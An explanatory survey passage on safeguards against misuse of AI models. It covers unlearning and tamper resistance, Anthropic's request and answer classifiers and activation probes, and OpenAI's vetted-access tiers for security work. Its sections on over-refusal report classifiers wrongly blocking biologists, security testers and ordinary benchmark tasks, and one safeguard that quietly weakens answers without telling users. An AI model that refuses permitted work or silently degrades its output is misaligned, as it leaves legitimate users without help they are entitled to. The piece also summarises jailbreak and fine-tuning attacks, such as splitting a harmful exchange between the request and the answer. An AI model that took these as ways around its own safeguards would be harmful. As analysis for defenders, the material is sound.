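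How long the defence lasted depended heavily on the choice of penalty. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model whenever the attacker's training went badly, this disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. The defence eventually held for all 64 steps when they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible next words.

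They then attacked a protected Llama 3 8B in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. In the table of WMDP scores, the number after the arrow is the average over all attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

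RMU lost nearly all its effect in biology and chemistry, while TAR kept most of its effect. But TAR also lowered general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for RMU. Few companies would accept that loss to protect against users they have no contact with. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* similarly argues that defences against fine-tuning in general tend to damage knowledge they should preserve.

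TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against the protected model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that compliance is easier to relearn than detailed knowledge.

The averages also make TAR look stronger than it is, since an attacker will use whichever attack works best. Tamirisa and colleagues report that the defence was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those in the rehearsals. They expected later work to fix this easily and showed that they could patch particular weaknesses, but a developer can only patch the weaknesses it finds before release.

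Success is also hard to interpret, because TAR aims to make fine-tuning fail, and the usual way to detect hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the model and see what returns. Deeb and Roger point out that tests based on how fast a model relearns have trouble with defences of this kind. A model could pass such a test with all its knowledge still in the weights, where a different kind of attack might reach it.

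### What later testers found

Outside tests have been less favourable than the inventors' own. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which simple variations on fine-tuning defeated TAR or SEAM, a defence with the same purpose. It also tests both defences against attacks that involve no fine-tuning, which their designers had not planned for, and finds them vulnerable.

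Other defences have the same problem. According to *TamperBench* (2026), inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but no defence has withstood more than several hundred under outside red-teaming. Inventors choose their own attacks and measures of success, which probably explains part of the gap. TamperBench provides a shared test, and its first round covered 21 open-weight models and nine attacks.

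The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands is also a poor measure of security, because thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The defender has to run far more steps than the attacker. With one simulated attack per round, TAR's 750 rounds of 64 steps total 48,000, nearly a hundred times as many as in a typical test attack. And only one attacker has to succeed, because that person can upload the altered weights for everyone else.

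Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that many open-weight models are already circulating with their safeguards disabled or after being fine-tuned for harmful tasks. Altered image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Tamper resistance that stopped only casual users would therefore still prevent some harm, as long as more skilled users didn't share their altered models.

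New unlearning methods keep appearing, but many of the experiments have changed little since 2024. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) both run their WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B, the smallest model on which Li and colleagues tried RMU. Both measure success in these tests by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, which can't show whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. Results on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 are also weak evidence about the much more capable open models of 2026. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* tests for removal better because it adopts Deeb and Roger's approach of retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others.

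As of autumn 2026, no outside evaluation appears to have found that any method withstands a well-resourced adversary, and the inventors do not claim that RMU, K-FADE or TAR does. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited budget and explicitly exclude anyone who could spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining. Li and colleagues say that malicious users can trivially restore unlearned information to a model whose weights are public.

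Better unlearning would not fully solve this. A method that removed every trace of a subject would leave a model much like one trained on filtered data, so an attack would take at most as much effort as teaching the model the subject from scratch. TAR is more ambitious because it tries both to remove the knowledge and to make it hard to train back in. If a version of TAR worked without reducing the model's general ability too much, it could protect open weights better than filtering does, but the outside tests so far give little reason to expect one soon.

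Developers could at least attack their own models before release to measure how well the safeguards hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer has reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

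## Refusal training and classifiers that screen requests and answers

A developer that keeps its weights private mostly avoids fine-tuning attacks, because outsiders can only send requests and read the answers. Attackers have to find wording that gets a harmful answer. Developers defend against this by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running classifiers alongside it that screen requests and answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its classifiers in two detailed papers, in January 2025 and January 2026.

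Refusal training usually begins with human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, which for a harmful request is normally a refusal. The developer trains a reward model r on these choices, so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) approximates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with high rewards. Adversarial training extends this training to known jailbreaks.

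Refusal training leaves gaps because it covers a limited collection of requests, and an attacker can search for wording unlike any of them. The feedback that teaches the model to refuse also trains it to be helpful, and a harmful request written like chemistry homework may resemble the requests the model learned to answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with refusal training alone, on thousands of generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical-weapons questions. The model blocked only 14% of them. It would do much better in everyday use, since the team had kept only prompts that worked on a model with no refusal training. But a real attacker would also discard the prompts that fail.

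On a sample of prompts from human testers, refusal training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. A classifier that screened requests cut it to 2%, and a second classifier that screened answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because testers had reworded many questions so heavily that even a model without safeguards no longer gave the harmful details.

A separate classifier helps partly because it can screen the answer itself, however the user worded the request. The developer can also retrain the classifier in response to a new attack without changing the main model.

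### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's classifiers start from a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. The chemical-weapons version permits explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found that including the list's permitted content was essential for limiting wrong refusals.

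They turned the list into classifiers as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes answers to them.
2. A second model discards any examples in which the first one refused by accident.
3. The team makes varied copies of the rest by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
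5. The team adds harmless requests written by contractors and fine-tunes one language model to judge requests and another to judge answers.

Synthetic examples are useful because real conversations about making nerve agents are scarce. But a classifier that does well on synthetic examples may do worse on real ones, as Chen and colleagues found when filtering training documents. The harmless requests from contractors partly reduce this risk.

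### Stopping an answer midway

After each token, Anthropic's output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer when this estimate passes a threshold. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a classifier that waited for the complete answer would either delay every answer or act too late.

For an answer of T tokens with a label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), training minimises

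L = λ·L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the classifier's estimate after the first t tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true label. L_next, weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it reduces overfitting.

In use, one high score is enough to end an answer, and later low scores can't undo it. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far rather than the score at the current token. Doing this from the start made training unstable, because each example then adjusted the classifier at only one token. They blended the two:

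p_t = (1 − ω)·(score at token t) + ω·(highest score up to token t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The classifier also depends on the software around it. A software error caused one tester's apparent defeat of the whole system by letting up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on the first system

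Sharma and colleagues recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten CBRN questions. Another language model scored the answers, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

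The attackers spent roughly 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five.

These results came from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too many for a commercial product. The team then built a lighter version for chemical weapons only, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations (0.38%) and increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%.

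The abstract presents the human testing and the low refusal rate together, although they belong to different systems. The refusal rate also depends on which subjects the classifiers cover. With the improved method and the prototype's broader CBRN list, about 1.74% of ordinary traffic triggered the classifiers, more than four times the 0.38% that the chemical-weapons version added.

A public contest in February 2025 gave better evidence about a chemical-weapons screen. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions past the screen. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

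The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have patched them. It patched its classifiers after participants in a separate bounty program found a universal jailbreak, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

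### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, criticised the bounty for asking only for universal jailbreaks. He argued that a method that worked on only some of the ten questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues made this choice because a novice needs help with nearly every step and can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a jailbreak that works only some of the time is of limited use. They give the example of a process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

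This is persuasive for a complete novice, but the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and leaves out what the attacker can find elsewhere. A trained chemist may need help with just one step, in which case the 60% is the relevant figure. The number of questions answered is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of universal jailbreaks, as Sharma and colleagues do.

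### Judging the request and the answer together

The first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited this division. Some used requests that looked innocent to the request classifier, and others produced answers that looked innocent when read without the request.

Such attacks tend to make the model less capable, which limits their value. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second only about half. Attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capabilities less.

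To close this gap, the team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The existing request classifier worked well when they extended its input to include the answer, so they didn't need a new training method.

In tests with human attackers, four jailbreaks got the old system to answer every question with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But the exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer.

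### The cost of a two-stage screen

Nearly all exchanges are harmless, so a provider can save most of this computation by giving each exchange a quick check first. In the two-stage version, a small classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. The small classifier can flag harmless exchanges fairly often, because a flag only triggers a second check and doesn't block the exchange.

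Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges, and the large classifier costs three units of computation per exchange. Running it on everything costs 3 million units. In Anthropic's version, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one, or one unit here, and passed on about 10% of the traffic:

| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier on everything | None | 1,000,000 × 3 | 3,000,000 |
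| Small classifier, then large | 1,000,000 × 1 | 100,000 × 3 | 1,300,000 |
| Nearly free first stage that passes on 5.5% | About 0 | 55,000 × 3 | 165,000 |

In general, the compute used per exchange is c₁ + e·c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the two stages and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage passes on. In the middle row, the small first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of the total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little, and a larger saving would require a first stage that uses less compute.

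The two-stage version needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier. By this arithmetic, the two stages alone account for a factor of about 2.3, and the rest of the reduction came from newer models and other engineering.

The drawback is that the large classifier never examines an attack that the small one fails to flag. If the small classifier flags 98 of 100 attacks and the large one recognises 95% of those, the system stops about 93. The team set the small classifier's threshold so that it would flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, but that doesn't guarantee it will flag new kinds of attack.

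Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, but that its first stage checks for a topic, such as biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak or harmful content.

### Probes that read the model's activations

The nearly free first stage is a linear probe. As a model reads and writes, it produces activations, the long lists of numbers that unlearning methods such as RMU try to disrupt. A probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

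p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one token, and w and b are values that the developer learns from labelled exchanges. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

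Training a probe is harder than it looks from the formula, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to score them partway through. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, even though the paragraph is harmless.

The team made two changes. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm, and they weighted the penalty at each token by

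w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ), summed over all tokens s

where z_t is the averaged score before its conversion into a probability, and τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A token that the probe considers harmless gets almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless at little cost. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a great deal of weight, which is appropriate because one alarm would end the answer.

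On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, which was better than the small classifier and almost as good as the large one. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone. Their errors were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, which matters because a second layer of defence adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

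These results are less convincing because the attacks were a fixed collection from people who had not been trying to beat a probe, and because the team chose the best combination of scores on the same data they used to test it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which matters a good deal to the biologists who use these models.

### How the later versions performed

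The final system runs a probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It then combines their scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. For each version, Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

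| Version | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the separate classifiers in this comparison increased computation by about 23.7%, the figure Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system increases it by less than 1%.

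Cunningham and colleagues report a final refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, compared with 0.38% for the first published system. Anthropic had already reduced the rate to 0.073% before any of the new designs, so their improvement on refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests.

The evidence for greater robustness is even weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. If the system had been as easy to break as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found three to four vulnerabilities on average, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions, the bounties and the guarded models between some of the tests. The results for the three newer designs together are stronger evidence of improvement than the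 final row alone.

The two-stage version shows that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, listed on the site of the ICLR machine-learning conference, calls this version production-grade and says that no attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an undefended model's. The bounty's attackers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. But a footnote in the January 2026 paper says that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

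Later tests of other models had similar results. More than 1,000 hours of bounty testing found no universal jailbreak for the hacking safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that testing of the model's successor by two outside organisations, and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

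### Blocked biologists and security testers

Fable 5 also had much broader classifiers than the earlier systems. At launch, Anthropic blocked it from answering almost all biology questions. When a classifier flagged a question, a less capable Claude model answered instead, which the company calls a fallback. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task over harmless requests.

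An anonymous biologist made the fullest complaint in the essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist wrote that Fable 5's launch rules kept people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and that a history of interest in biology might be enough to get every question blocked. The essay also accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk without showing much competence in biology, and its author fears that these claims will lead to regulation that delays new treatments.

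Anthropic replied to the general complaint in August with *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), conceding that it knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users. The post argues that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also points out that beneficial and harmful research overlap. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

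*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a real case of this overlap. In May 2026, a classifier flagged a request for help with a grant application for a project that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The user was affiliated with a military research institute. Grant applications are routine in biology, and the wording of this one was not enough to determine what the user intended.

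The disagreement is over how much harm a missed dangerous request does compared with a wrongly blocked harmless one. If missing one dangerous request does as much harm as wrongly blocking a million harmless ones, a developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, and a very broad filter makes sense. But wrong blocks may do more than annoy users if they slow medical research. Neither Anthropic's post nor the biologist's essay estimates either harm. The fallback makes a wrong block less harmful because the user still gets an answer, but a researcher who needs the stronger model loses the benefit of using it.

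Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the list of permitted and forbidden biology, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. It says this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company accepts that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Its solution for professionals in these fields is vetted access.

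The 85% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many fallbacks there were before, or how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. The refusal rate can also be low across all traffic but high for scientists. If 1% of exchanges concerned laboratory biology and all the refusals occurred in those exchanges, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of the biology exchanges were refused.

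Security work raises the same problem, because defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws in software. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let users search for vulnerabilities, and it reports that its hacking safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction comes from allowing work that Anthropic used to block, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The system still sends requests for penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), exploit writing and scans of compiled programs to a weaker model.

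Anthropic's benchmark results provide some evidence that safeguards wrongly block tasks outside biology. The hacking and biology safeguards interrupted Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 during OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, and Anthropic scored the interrupted tasks as zero.

### Harms that the classifiers leave out

Both papers test their classifiers only on CBRN weapons. Fable 5 extended the approach to hacking and to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in 2025 that the company was trying to target "the most pernicious" misuses, not block every one.

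Another Fable 5 safeguard makes the model less effective when people use it to develop competing models. It does this without switching to another model, and Willison (2026) points out that users don't see when it acts. Anthropic expects it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A biologist who gets a fallback notice can complain about it, but someone affected by this safeguard by mistake may conclude that the model is bad at the work.

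Neither paper covers fraud, harassment or political deception. In principle, a developer could write a list of rules for fraud and train a classifier on it in the same way, but the classifier would have the same limitation as data filtering. A bank and a thief can send identical messages asking a customer to confirm a payment, and a classifier that reads only the exchange can't distinguish the bank's request from the thief's.

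## Restricting powerful capabilities to vetted users

Vetted access relies on checking who is sending a request, which a provider can do even when a defender and an attacker would send the same one. It suits security work because security staff do much of what criminals do. For example, to find out whether a flaw in a company's server is serious, a tester writes the same program a thief would write to exploit it.

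OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in September 2026. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, one level above High in its own scale of dangerous capabilities. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full capabilities. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government and some companies, which OpenAI declined to name.

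A later test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some idea of what OpenAI was holding back. AISI switched off Astra's safeguards and had the model attack Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra obtained the target administrator credentials in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 and in a median time of 42.6 hours. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed $168 and 15.4 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

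### What identity adds to the text

Suppose 1% of the people who ask for a working exploit mean to use it illegally, and they word the request exactly as defenders do. A classifier that reads only the text has to refuse all of them or none. Now suppose the provider checks everyone who wants this kind of help, and 90% of the defenders pass but only 5% of the attackers. The share of attackers among approved users is

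(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.06%

After the check, about one in 1,800 approved users is an attacker, compared with one in 100 before it. Because 90% of defenders pass but only 5% of attackers do, the check cuts the odds that a user is an attacker by a factor of 18 (0.90/0.05). If attackers can also buy or steal approved accounts, so that 20% of them get in, the factor falls to 4.5. The 10% of defenders who fail the check get no help, and they probably include many honest people with no employer to vouch for them.

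Vetting also makes it easier for a provider to monitor use, because it can look more closely at a few thousand named accounts than at the whole public. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) argue that managed access reduces illegitimate use and provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

### Who gets what under Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its scheme for security work, in May 2026 and split it into two tiers in August, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, including exploit development and advanced vulnerability research.

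Adults, businesses and governments can apply for Blue. Red is open only to approved businesses and a few individuals granted exceptions. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen security more widely. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and can't resell their access or build it into a product for customers.

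Even after approval, an administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, and users then have to select it for their requests. This limits the damage from a stolen login or a careless employee, since most people in a company don't need a model that will write exploits.

At the end of November 2026, the tiers worked as follows:

| Model | No approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
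| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

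This is a staged release, in which a provider starts with a small group and admits more users as it learns how they use the model. In September, OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's hacking capabilities through Blue once it was confident in the model's calibration. Nearly three months later, Blue users still got standard safeguards on Astra unless they worked in an organisation with Red approval, so an independent researcher who had passed every identity check had the same safeguards as the general public.

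OpenAI trained the Cyber models specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company needed them because Blue removes the screening around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusal training in its weights. On OpenAI's own set of advanced hacking requests, Sol completed 1.5% with the screening and 2.0% without it, while GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. These were the kinds of request that Red is meant for, so the result doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

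A higher completion rate also does not mean better work. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than Sol on an OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. So in August, Red customers were mostly getting a model that refused less often, with better skills in a few specialised tasks.

OpenAI announced a new model on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The company says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to build exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. They sent 304 critical findings to the Linux developers with proposed fixes. OpenAI planned to extend the model to every Red customer within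 weeks, but at the end of November access still required separate approval.

### Records and withdrawal

Daybreak approval doesn't include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI stores no copy of a customer's exchanges. Customers can get it separately, but to use it with GPT-6 Cyber, they must set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing and send requests only from approved internet addresses. GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. These conditions matter because a provider that can't examine what an approved user did has little basis for withdrawing approval.

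In August, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew Blue from the affected individuals and apologised. It invited them to apply again but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. It also didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. At the time, anyone who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal, and support staff couldn't overturn or explain the decision.

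### One Anthropic model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the same model under two names with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to approved users. Security professionals who want to avoid Fable's fallback to a weaker model therefore need approval to use Mythos. Anthropic also runs Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity coalition it launched shortly before OpenAI introduced Daybreak.

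Using one model for both public and approved users saves the work of training another, but it makes the public product more dependent on its classifiers. If Fable and Mythos share weights, a jailbreak that gets past Fable's classifiers gives the attacker much of what an approved Mythos user has. A jailbreak of the public Astra doesn't give access to GPT-6 Cyber, because OpenAI trained that model separately. Separate training has a limited advantage, though, because AISI found in its test that Astra is already a capable attacker without its safeguards.

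### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An attacker who can't pass the checks can try to use the account of someone who has. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device they plug in or tap. This stops an attacker who has only tricked a user into revealing a password. It does much less against an attacker who has taken over the user's computer, because the user has already logged in.

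Companies often connect their own software to a model with an API key, a secret string of characters that a thief could copy. A key for GPT-6 Cyber works only from a list of approved internet addresses, so a stolen key is useless anywhere else. An attacker already inside the customer's network could still use it, and security firms are attractive targets for this sort of intrusion.

Shared access is harder to detect than stolen access. OpenAI forbids customers from submitting requests on behalf of outsiders, but when a consultant does this for a friend, the requests still come from the expected account, computer and IP address.

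Dishonest employees have the same advantage, because OpenAI may verify a business as an organisation instead of checking each member of staff, which leaves the employer to decide whom to trust. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't show whether a target's owner had agreed to the test. A verified tester could ask for help getting into a hospital's patient database that the tester has no permission to access. OpenAI relies on legal attestations and monitoring to address this. A provider could go further by making customers register the systems they want to test and prove that they control them or have the owner's consent. But this would be slow, and it wouldn't suit researchers who use their own machines to look for flaws in widely used software.

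### Who is left out, and who decides

Legitimate defenders were complaining about refusals before Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models refused many of them at high rates, a problem Daybreak's tiers were partly meant to fix. By November, according to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers had told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

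They have a point, since open models are only months behind closed ones. The attacker's model may be weaker than Astra but still help more with a particular exploit, because it doesn't refuse. But the disadvantage is smaller than a comparison with Astra suggests, because GPT-6 Sol refuses Blue users less often. The disadvantage falls mostly on people who need exploits for their work and can't join an organisation with Red approval.

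Small and foreign groups may also find approval harder to get. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely, which a bank with fifty security staff can demonstrate more easily than a student in Nairobi who looks for flaws at weekends. Through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services, in the United States and abroad. This should help a hospital or water company that can't afford the tools, but it does less for a lone researcher who struggles to get approved.

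Governments can negotiate access to restricted models. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, is to get trusted access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the two companies have together committed up to £200 million, largely in computing and model credits. A university laboratory in a smaller country might do equally useful work but lacks comparable bargaining power.

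Vetting gives the provider a lot of power over who counts as legitimate. Fortune reports that OpenAI treats sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve large customers. It also has a reason to be cautious, because an attack traced to an approved account would be very embarrassing. Neither motive gives OpenAI much reason to approve a researcher who specializes in breaking its own safeguards and has to ask it for permission. An outside body that heard appeals would help, even if it overturned only a few decisions.

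Governments can overrule providers' decisions about who gets access to a model. According to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), the US government switched off Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 and allowed its release about three weeks later, while keeping OpenAI's GPT-5.6 under a controlled release. A foreign hospital that depends on a restricted model therefore needs continued approval from both the company and the company's government.

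### Stolen weights and copied abilities

Account checks work only while the provider controls every copy of the model. Someone who stole the weights could run them without an account, as with any open-weight model. Theft of a Cyber model would be more damaging, because GPT-6 Cyber already complies with far more requests than the public Astra, whose refusals a thief would first have to fine-tune away. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, which is an obstacle for most amateurs but not for a state.

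Approving more customers doesn't in itself create more copies of the weights, because customers send requests to computers that someone else runs. But OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6 Cyber through Amazon's cloud service. This presumably puts the weights on Amazon's machines too, so a second company has to keep them secure.

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without stealing its weights. According to UA.News, OpenAI has reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models. An approved account would be especially useful for copying hacking skills, because it returns answers the public model refuses to give. But distillation usually takes many requests, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

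### Rebuilding a restricted tool from its paper

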